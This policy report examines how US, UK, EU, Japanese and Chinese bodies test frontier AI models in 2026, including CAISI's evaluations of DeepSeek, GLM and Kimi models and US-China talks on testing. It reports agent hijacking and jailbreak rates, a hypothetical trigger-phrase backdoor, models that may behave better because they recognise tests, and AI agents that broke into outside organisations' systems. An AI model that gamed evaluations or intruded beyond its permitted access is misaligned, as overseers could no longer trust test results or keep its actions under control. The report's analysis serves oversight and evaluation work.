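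OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after the reversal, and UK AISI has tested it with its safeguards removed. The institute therefore has deep access again to at least one new American model, but the published results do not show whether it had the model before the public did.

Excluding a second government from testing can mean losing a second opinion on the results. Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, and both saw newer models behave better. But according to XenoSpectrum, they disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the newer models realising more often that they are being tested. In the second case, the tests would have become less informative, which is important to know before a release. A company or government that tests alone is more likely to miss such a problem.

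### What EU law allows

British testers depend on companies' voluntary cooperation, but the EU has a legal power to demand access. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer has not supplied enough information to show whether it is following the law. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate serious risks at EU level, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an online connection or other technical means. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

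The Commission's power to test models under Article 92 took effect on 2 August 2026. ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 about five weeks later, but that access does not appear to have come through this power. ENISA handles cybersecurity, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the Act. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) describes the access as the result of negotiations, and BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts their length at five months. The Commission is not known to have used Article 92 to test a model so far.

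ENISA's access also differed from what UK AISI usually gets. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that by September, selected partners had been using Mythos 5 for three months. ENISA was testing how well the model finds weaknesses in computer systems but had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026). BDM reports that the agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This testing can help Europe defend itself, but it gives the EU no say over whether a model is safe enough to release.

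Article 92 would not easily fill that gap. The Act regulates models that companies put on the European market and gives the Commission no general right to test a model before its release there. A developer can keep a model out of Europe, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. The Commission's demand could also conflict with an American export order, forcing the company to break one government's rules to obey the other's. In June Anthropic publicly disagreed with Washington but complied within hours. The EU's power is likely to work best on models already on sale in Europe, which the Commission can partly test without anyone's help.

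### Why allies have to wait

The White House gave the best reason for making allies wait, which is that American systems need protection first. A model that finds flaws faster than people can fix them gives whoever has it an advantage, and each new user adds some risk of a leak. Lutnick's June letter refers to "diversion risks", meaning the danger that a model reaches someone other than the approved user.

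Allies can make the same argument for getting the model early. Their banks and power grids have flaws too, and over 100 American companies and agencies had Mythos 5 more than two months before ENISA did. When an American user finds a flaw in software that Europeans also use, the maker can fix it for everyone, but that doesn't help with systems used only in Europe.

The risk of diversion is also much smaller for a government laboratory than for dozens of companies. UK AISI had handled unreleased models since 2024, and it can test a model on the developer's own servers without receiving a copy. Computing power is another weak reason to exclude it, since one institute would normally need far less than 70 organisations using a model every day. The official's other explanation, that the developers are American, amounts to a claim that the United States should have priority access to models built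 there, which is not a security argument.

Allies therefore share some access, but not freely. A company has to agree to the test, and the US government can delay or forbid it. Even when both consent, contracts and classification can keep the results from a partner. The decisions in 2026 also came quickly and with little explanation, so a British tester could not have planned a year's work around them. Between June and October, the US government barred every ally from two models, restored their access in stages, asked companies to withhold new models from Britain, and then dropped the request.

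The restrictions have a downside for the United States too. Axios warned in June that the ban could convince foreign governments and companies not to build their future on American AI, and French leaders responded by calling for faster support for Mistral, the French developer. A more predictable arrangement would let vetted British testers start on the same day as CAISI's testers, as they could in 2024, and would specify in advance which results the two governments may exchange. Washington would give up little secrecy, because the company would already be willing to show British testers the model.

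## Governments testing a rival's models without its help

The United States can test many of the leading Chinese models without anyone's consent, because their developers publish the weights. An American laboratory can download them from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and the developer can't withdraw the model if the results are embarrassing. Britain, by contrast, needs an American company's consent to test that company's new model, and sometimes the US government's as well.

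CAISI has published at least six evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025. The Trump administration has used these evaluations to promote American AI, which makes it harder for other countries to trust the results.

### The first report on DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other federal agencies. The gap in ability was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also found that one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5-mini, did similar work for 35% less on average, even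 though DeepSeek was known for low prices.

The differences in security were much larger. CAISI tested agents for hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads while doing a task for a user. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away their users' login details. R1-0528 also answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

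CAISI also tested for censorship and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. In a later test of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the DeepSeek report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI produced the report under the administration's AI Action Plan, which required it to study Chinese models' abilities and weaknesses, how widely people use them, and the state of international competition. A government may reasonably want to know all of this, but the report addressed both whether DeepSeek's models are dangerous and whether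 customers should prefer American ones. Lutnick's department had an interest in the answer to the second question.

### How CAISI measures a lag in months

In its next report on DeepSeek, published on 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. To get there it treated models as students and test tasks as exam questions, a method that psychologists call item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

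p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI calculates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving. To calculate the lag in months, CAISI finds when American models reached DeepSeek V4's level, which they did with GPT-5.

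DeepSeek's own results had put DeepSeek V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The scores on individual tests explain much of the disagreement. V4 matched or beat Opus 4.6 on three mathematics tests and came within a point of it on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions. It fell well behind on two tests that aren't public: PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language (44% against 60%), and a set of abstract puzzles (46% against 63%).

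That pattern would be expected if public questions had leaked into DeepSeek's training data. But the model also trailed on a set of hacking exercises that CAISI has made public, so it may simply be weaker at some kinds of work. CAISI notes that it chose its tests before seeing any results, which rules out picking the ones on which DeepSeek did worst, though the size of the lag still depends on the mix of tests. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields, including abstract reasoning, but left that field out of its next report, so the two estimates aren't strictly comparable.

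The May report also reversed the earlier finding on price. CAISI found only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, with ability similar to DeepSeek V4's that didn't cost much more per token, and DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests. Publishing this result suggests that CAISI wasn't only trying to advertise American products.

### GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the centre runs a Chinese model. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on rented cloud servers with the settings that Z.ai recommends. It then repeated two tests whose results Z.ai had already published, to check that it had set the model up properly. On mathematics it used a prompt written by Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

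| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning known flaws into attacks | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: hacking exercises | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench: rewriting programs | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond: science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| SMT 2025: school mathematics | 97.8% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 95.0% |

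CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. It found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Judging by those release dates, Z.ai was about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

GLM-5.2's security results were better than DeepSeek's. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, although it gave way sooner than closed American models to attacks that CAISI's software had tailored to it. It refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, even with a jailbreak, but never refused to build working attacks when CAISI stated no such purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models.

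### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an online product on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Without waiting for the weights, the British and American institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They ran a reduced set of tests because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so on 20 of 41 tasks on average. In "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

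Shen (2026) noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name the American models, which averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Kimi K3 lagged behind models on general sale or models available only to approved users. Small differences in procedure also affect scores. The joint assessment scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's own report had scored it at 21.4% six days earlier. UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 more fully once its weights were released.

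Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was stronger still. The company announced it on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, as saying that to the best of their knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. Z.ai said that it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model with its refusal training, but can run it without the screening and monitoring.

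Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64–100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but governments were also worried about the model. CAISI had published its own assessment on 17 September, calling GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's institute followed on 30 October, finding the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). When a model's weights are public, any number of governments can test it and check one another's results.

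### Objections to the American method

CAISI's choice of American models for comparison is open to criticism, and so is its choice of which versions to test. For the ability tests in the GLM-5.2 report, developers gave CAISI versions of their models with the outer safeguards off, including the filters that block dangerous requests. For the safety tests, CAISI used the public versions, with the filters on. The American models therefore look more capable than the versions customers can buy, and safer than they would be without the safeguards. GLM-5.2 had no such filters in either test.

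CAISI says it removes the filters to measure a model's full ability, and that it tests GLM-5.2 without them because a company that downloads and runs the model itself gets no filters from Z.ai. Both reasons are sound, but they apply to different questions. The safety comparison shows businesses what they get from two ways of buying AI. It is weaker evidence that Chinese developers train their models less carefully, and CAISI warns that Z.ai's online service might give different results.

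Outsiders can repeat most of the ability tests because the tasks are public. The safety tests, including the one for hijacking, are private. This prevents leaks, but it also means that Chinese researchers can't check the findings that reflect worst on Chinese companies. The set of malicious hacking requests contains only 30 items, so at a refusal rate near 50%, the standard error would be about nine percentage points.

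American politicians have drawn commercial conclusions from such findings. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models that combines security warnings with a complaint that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative. That complaint would apply even if Chinese models were perfectly safe, and the report's first recommendation is to build such an alternative.

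The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. A Chinese magazine translated the proposal and, in an introduction carried in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), dismissed the "security threats" as a means of lobbying for the suppression of China. The introduction isn't an official statement or a reply to CAISI, and it doesn't dispute any particular test result. Still, a Chinese official who shared its view would see little reason to help American testers improve their work.

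### What Chinese institutes test

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier AI risks in July 2025. It sets yellow lines, which give early warning, and red lines, which no model should cross. According to GCSP, the framework calls for testing models for extreme risks before release. GCSP also notes that TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, has a separate tier for advanced models, starting near 10²⁶ computing operations in training.

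The laboratory's first test report, also from July 2025, covered American and Chinese models. None crossed a red line. None reached the yellow line in hacking, but most did in persuasion. For most models, the laboratory couldn't rule out that they had also reached it in biology and chemistry. The hacking result is badly out of date, given what GLM-5.3 can do. Concordia has since opened a monitoring platform that scores models from both countries on cyberattack, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

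China has no single counterpart to CAISI. The closest is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched around the Paris summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University. The association mainly represents its members abroad, while they do the technical work. A foreign government seeking a partner for a joint test would probably end up working with one of the members.

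The table compares CAISI's published reports on Chinese models with the Shanghai laboratory's first report.

| Subject | CAISI | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Tests ability and refusals | Tests ability |
| Biology and chemistry | Tests whether models answer sensitive biology questions | Tests hazardous knowledge in both fields |
| Hijacking of agents | Tests it | Not a separate subject |
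| Persuasion | No published test | Tests it |
| Deception and self-replication | No published test | Tests both |
| Political censorship | Tests it | No test |

Both institutions study hacking and biology, but in biology they measure different things. CAISI records whether a model answers and in how much detail, and says it does not check whether the answer is right. A model could therefore do badly on CAISI's test by confidently giving useless instructions. CAISI's reports include no equivalent of the Chinese tests for loss of control, although American companies and UK AISI work on the subject. Censorship is the least promising topic for a shared test because the two governments disagree about which answers are correct.

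The closest match is between hacking tests run by CAISI and the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai's description of its model, *GLM-5.3*, shows that it ran all 41 ExploitBench tasks with a limit of 300 rounds, as CAISI does. The scores still aren't directly comparable. Z.ai ran the model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while CAISI used its own version of the test. Z.ai also combined the results of three "revisions", apparently repeated runs, and credited the model with anything it achieved in any of them. A model that completes a step in one run out of three on average would get credit for that step about 70% of the time under this method.

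CAISI and Z.ai could settle such differences by exchanging logs, much as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did with their differing results on school mathematics. CAISI, an American government laboratory, has already confirmed the Chinese company's science and mathematics results without talking to it, by reproducing them to check its own set-up.

### The limits of testing from outside

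If a model succeeds at a task in an outside test, that is strong evidence that it has the capability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks it. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once, so it can attack a small, poorly defended network on its own, whatever Moonshot or the Chinese government might say. CAISI had the weights of GLM-5.2 but ran the model as published, without removing its refusals, which a criminal or an intelligence service could do. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

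Even a tester who holds the weights may miss some faults. The House committee warned that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A developer could, for example, train a model to write insecure code only when a rare phrase appears. CAISI has reported no such behaviour, but its GLM-5.2 report includes no test for it.

Outside testing also comes late. CAISI published its results on GLM-5.2 a month after the model's release. Even the 72-hour turnaround that the American think tank wants would be too slow to stop a dangerous model from spreading, though it would warn defenders earlier.

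The method also depends on the rival continuing to publish weights. If Chinese companies hold them back for longer, or keep their best models closed, American testers will have only the online product, as they did with Kimi K3. Chinese testers already have as little access, or less. They can download gpt-oss, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their closed models in mainland China, and a Chinese institute that sent thousands of questions through foreign accounts could easily look like a company trying to distill the models. Neither government can test a model that the other side's companies haven't released, unless the developer gives it access.

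## The US–China dialogue on AI and what it says about testing

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI in formal talks since 2024. An agreement could give each country's testers access to things they can't get from outside, such as the other country's methods or an unreleased model. The clearest public reference to testing in these talks is one sentence in a speech by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 10 November 2026, and no Chinese account of the talks has included it so far.

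### Geneva in 2024 and Beijing in 2026

AI first appeared on the agenda of a meeting between the two countries' leaders in 2023, under President Biden. In May 2024 the governments held a separate dialogue on AI in Geneva and planned further rounds. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes official cooperation up to then as much more limited than cooperation between the two countries' universities or companies. Its examples of governments testing models together are the British and American institutes and the International Network.

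In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans would keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was valuable, but it did not require either country to test AI models or share information about them.

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. At the time, Bessent spoke of a planned protocol on best practices to address the danger from non-state actors. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he did not think the two countries would be having such discussions if China were in the lead. He said the administration would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the arrangement and then "roll those out to the world".

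On that description, the United States would supply the practices and China would adopt them. This is easy to defend in Washington because it gives China no say over American companies, but it is much less attractive to Beijing, which would be accepting American rules for its own industry.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September for trade talks that also covered AI. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the two countries now had an AI dialogue and might meet again in about two months. He also said that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks and that Beijing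 did not immediately say whether it accepted the alert system.

The Chinese account was even shorter. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua in China Daily, covers the AI talks in one sentence that adds nothing to the headline. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). AI had therefore become one item in a negotiation about tariffs and investment, led by economic officials on both sides.

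Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published a summary of the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both. They announce a dialogue that the White House called the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both passages say its purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, and both announce a communication channel for incidents, but neither mentions testing. The next exchange was to take place "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

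The two governments disagree about whether they settled on a name for the technology. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, they had decided to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text kept to "AI". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that Trump signed an executive order on 29 September to replace the older term. The disagreement is harmless while the two sides only exchange views. If they agreed to test certain models, they would have to define which ones, and "super intelligence" could mean anything from every chatbot to a system that doesn't exist yet.

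### The incident channel

The channel is the most concrete result of the talks, though the governments have published few details. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff it, which incidents it would cover or what a government should do after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

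Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing thinks the channel is a good place to start, because it requires the two sides to recognise shared vulnerabilities but not to trust each other first. He told Lim and Kok that the governments should name points of contact, classify incidents and agree on emergency procedures. Earlier direct lines have a poor record. After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

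Even with a well-staffed line, a government can only report what it knows. In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not realise its own system was responsible until several days after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, according to a letter to Bessent published by Senator Jim Banks's office in *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026). If the agents had broken into a Chinese company, Washington might have had nothing to report until Beijing was already investigating.

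The channel could eventually give the two countries a reason to compare tests. Officials might classify an incident by what the model involved could do next, such as copy itself to other machines or attack a power grid, and this would be easier if both countries measured those abilities in the same way. Neither government has publicly made this connection, however, and officials could instead classify incidents by the damage already done.

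### Bessent's sentence about testing

On 10 November Bessent spoke in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit that promotes ties between the two countries. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share "best practices" on how to test advanced models "before their release", and on how to make sure that people's judgement stays in charge of the technology. He also mentioned the incident channel, which they had already agreed. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) lists the same three items from the text the Treasury released.

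Exchanging best practices is the least demanding form of cooperation on testing. Bessent described the channel as agreed but said only that the two sides "expect" to exchange them.

His reference to models "before their release" concerns an exchange about how to test them, which is quite different from the access to unreleased models that allied governments have struggled to get. Testing methods tied to a release date would also not cover models that a company uses internally and never releases, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face. Banks's letter adds that Anthropic models had inadvertently entered the systems of three outside organisations, and that one of the models involved was an internal research model.

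Chinese coverage of the speech left out testing. Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, reported for Xinhua that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, which was only the general part of what Bessent said. EconoTimes describes pre-release checks as part of the expected US agenda and notes that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list them.

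### What the accounts of Shenzhen mention

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contains nothing else about AI.

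Bessent gave an American account to CNBC the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this very important. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the interview at some length but does not mention testing either.

The table compares what American officials and Chinese officials or state media said about AI at each stage.

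| Occasion in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 20 September | Dialogue exists, incident alerts proposed | The teams discussed AI |
| Washington, 23–25 September | Views on risks and benefits, incident channel | Views on risks and benefits, incident channel |
| Bessent's speech, 10 November | Testing practices, human judgement, incident channel | Shared risks, avoiding misunderstandings |
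| Shenzhen, 19 November | Humans involved in military decisions | Safety risks, AI under human control |

Human control is the only subject from Bessent's speech that both sides raised again at Shenzhen. Xi applied it to AI in general, while Bessent applied it to military action.

The lack of any mention of testing doesn't prove that the leaders or their staff avoided it, since Xinhua gave AI only one sentence. But Bessent had raised testing himself ten days earlier and was now listing the trip's achievements, so he would probably have mentioned an agreement on it. Testing more likely remained something the two sides expected to do.

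It is also unclear whether the dialogue held the separate session that both governments had announced for November. EconoTimes reported two days before Shenzhen that they had not given a date. The leaders' meeting may have taken the place of a session between officials, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. The report of his CNBC interview does not mention any other meeting.

### Distillation and chips

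On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Lim and Kok report that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, and that Beijing called the accusation "groundless".

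The two countries disagree about whether distillation is wrong and about who did it. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. It is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

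This dispute makes joint testing harder. Testers who want to understand a difference in scores need to read each other's logs, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did. But logs record a model's outputs, and often its reasoning, which is the material a company needs for distillation. The logs of a few hundred attempts would reveal little compared with the "industrial-scale" copying that Washington alleges, but an American company might still refuse to let Beijing see them, particularly if they showed its best model breaking into a network. Governments could avoid the problem by comparing only logs from open-weight models.

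Chips caused a second dispute. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access to computing power in foreign data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips they could not import. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

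Bessent defended the restrictions in his CNBC interview. He said China could still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, with a licence, but had ordered few while it tried to develop its own chips. He also argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks.

The rule did not stop the leaders from meeting or discussing AI. The two governments have so far kept the dialogue going by leaving chips out of it, as they did in New York. That may work for an incident channel, which requires little of either side. Chips would be harder to leave out if the United States asked for access to Chinese models while restricting the chips that Chinese companies need to build them.

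### Rules, and room to catch up

Trump rejected global regulation of AI at Shenzhen, warning that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026). Trump had already said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Lim and Kok report that Beijing has also objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up, even though the statements above might make China seem the more willing partner. An agreed limit on model capabilities could easily have that effect. CAISI estimated that the best Chinese models of mid-2026 were several months behind the American frontier. If the two countries had agreed then to build nothing more capable than the best existing model, American companies would have stayed ahead or, at worst, been matched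 by Chinese ones. Beijing would also want to know whether models that American companies had not released counted towards that limit.

Bessent said in June that China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China regards this "zero sum" attitude as the main problem. He expected cooperation only on certain issues of common interest.

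Both governments therefore resist limits, the United States to protect its lead and China to catch up. Exchanging testing methods limits neither country, which may be why Bessent could propose it. Trump's objection to regulation doesn't apply to advice companies can ignore. Better tests would not slow Chinese companies much, unless their government used the results to delay a release.

### Companies outside the talks

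The American and Chinese companies that build the models have no formal role in the dialogue, as far as public accounts show. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, expected the talks to have little effect on the competition, because companies on both sides "will be pressing for an advantage". Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called in September for slower development so that safety could catch up, wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger.

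The companies' absence matters more for testing than for most subjects of diplomacy. A government can promise on its own to keep humans in charge of its missiles, but it can't promise to describe how OpenAI tests its models unless OpenAI has told it and allows it to pass the information on. American companies cooperate with CAISI voluntarily, and a company might stop if it suspected CAISI of passing its methods to Beijing.

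CAISI could still describe its own procedures, many of which it has published, though it has no single Chinese counterpart to describe them to.

### Does exchanging test methods help a rival?

Bucknall and colleagues examine four ways that cooperating with a rival on technical safety could harm a country. Cooperation could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, or help the rival more than the country itself. It could also expose secrets about other sensitive technology that the project deals with, such as weak points in a country's computer networks, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. They apply these concerns to four kinds of work.

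| Kind of work | What the rivals would do together | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Develop ways to confirm claims about a model or a data centre | A partner builds in a hidden way to cheat, or inspectors see security systems |
| Protocols | Write down agreed procedures and best practices | States shape the standards to suit their own industries |
| Infrastructure | Build shared software or computing facilities | A partner tampers with them or uses them for something else |
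| Evaluations | Develop test methods or test models jointly | A partner learns how to get more out of its own models |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification mechanisms and protocols the less difficult areas, though they don't advise against cooperating on the other two. Verification ranks well because it only confirms what one party has already stated. Checking a claim that a company trained a model on a particular dataset reveals less than finding out from scratch what data it used. An evaluation, by contrast, may uncover abilities nobody knew about. Protocols rank well because they mostly record knowledge both sides already have.

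The exchange that Bessent described could include testing protocols, evaluation methods or both. Officials could use "best practices" to mean advice to report how many attempts a model had and how many tokens it could use, or a file of the prompts and tools with which American testers got a model to break into a simulated company. The file would be useful to an attacker. The risk of the exchange therefore depends on its level of detail, which Bessent did not specify.

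The main worry about evaluations is that sharing them could spread elicitation techniques, which draw out more of a model's abilities. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. Testers found it useful, and developers then built it into some of their products. If an American institute discovered a similar trick today and shared it, Chinese companies could make their models stronger at almost no cost. A good test can also help a developer who wants a dangerous ability, because it shows whether each new version is getting closer.

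Much of this knowledge is already public, however. UK AISI has published how far larger token budgets improve hacking results, and the International Network has published its guide to automated tests. Anyone in China can read both. American and Chinese researchers also work together a great deal. In 2017 China became the largest source of foreign co-authors on American researchers' AI safety papers, and according to Bucknall and colleagues it has kept that position. Officials who exchanged methods at this level of detail would therefore give away very little.

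The other reply is that the United States benefits when Chinese testers do their work well. Suppose a Chinese laboratory tests a new model's hacking ability with too small a token budget. UK AISI's experiments suggest that this could hide much of the ability. If the company then publishes the weights because of that result, criminals everywhere get a tool that its makers underestimated. American defenders would have been safer if someone had told the laboratory to use a larger budget.

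The United States acted on similar reasoning in the early 1960s, when it shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental explosion would have endangered both countries, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Elicitation is a harder case because a better prompt makes a model more capable, unlike a lock, which does not make a bomb more powerful.

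It seems reasonable, then, to share general lessons about elicitation, such as how large a budget to use, and to withhold new techniques that would improve a model in ordinary use. The line between the two won't always be clear, and the US government is likely to draw it cautiously because it has classified its newest cyber test and the test's threshold.

### Where the two sides could begin

Banks, a Republican senator, suggested a rule for choosing subjects to raise with China. If a policy would be in America's interest even if it acted alone, it is worth asking China to do the same, because the United States loses nothing if China cheats. Home-country testing meets this standard. American companies already let CAISI examine many of their models before release, and the United States would gain if China's government examined Chinese models just as carefully. If Beijing broke a promise to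 do so, the United States would still benefit from its own tests.

Handing over secret test questions fails Banks's rule, since no government would do that without getting something in return. Exchanging methods that are already public easily satisfies the rule but achieves less. The rule therefore favours parallel testing, in which each country examines its own models, over joint testing. But parallel testing gives neither government a way to check that the other is testing properly. Banks separately asked Bessent which measures would be verifiable, so that China could not cheat.

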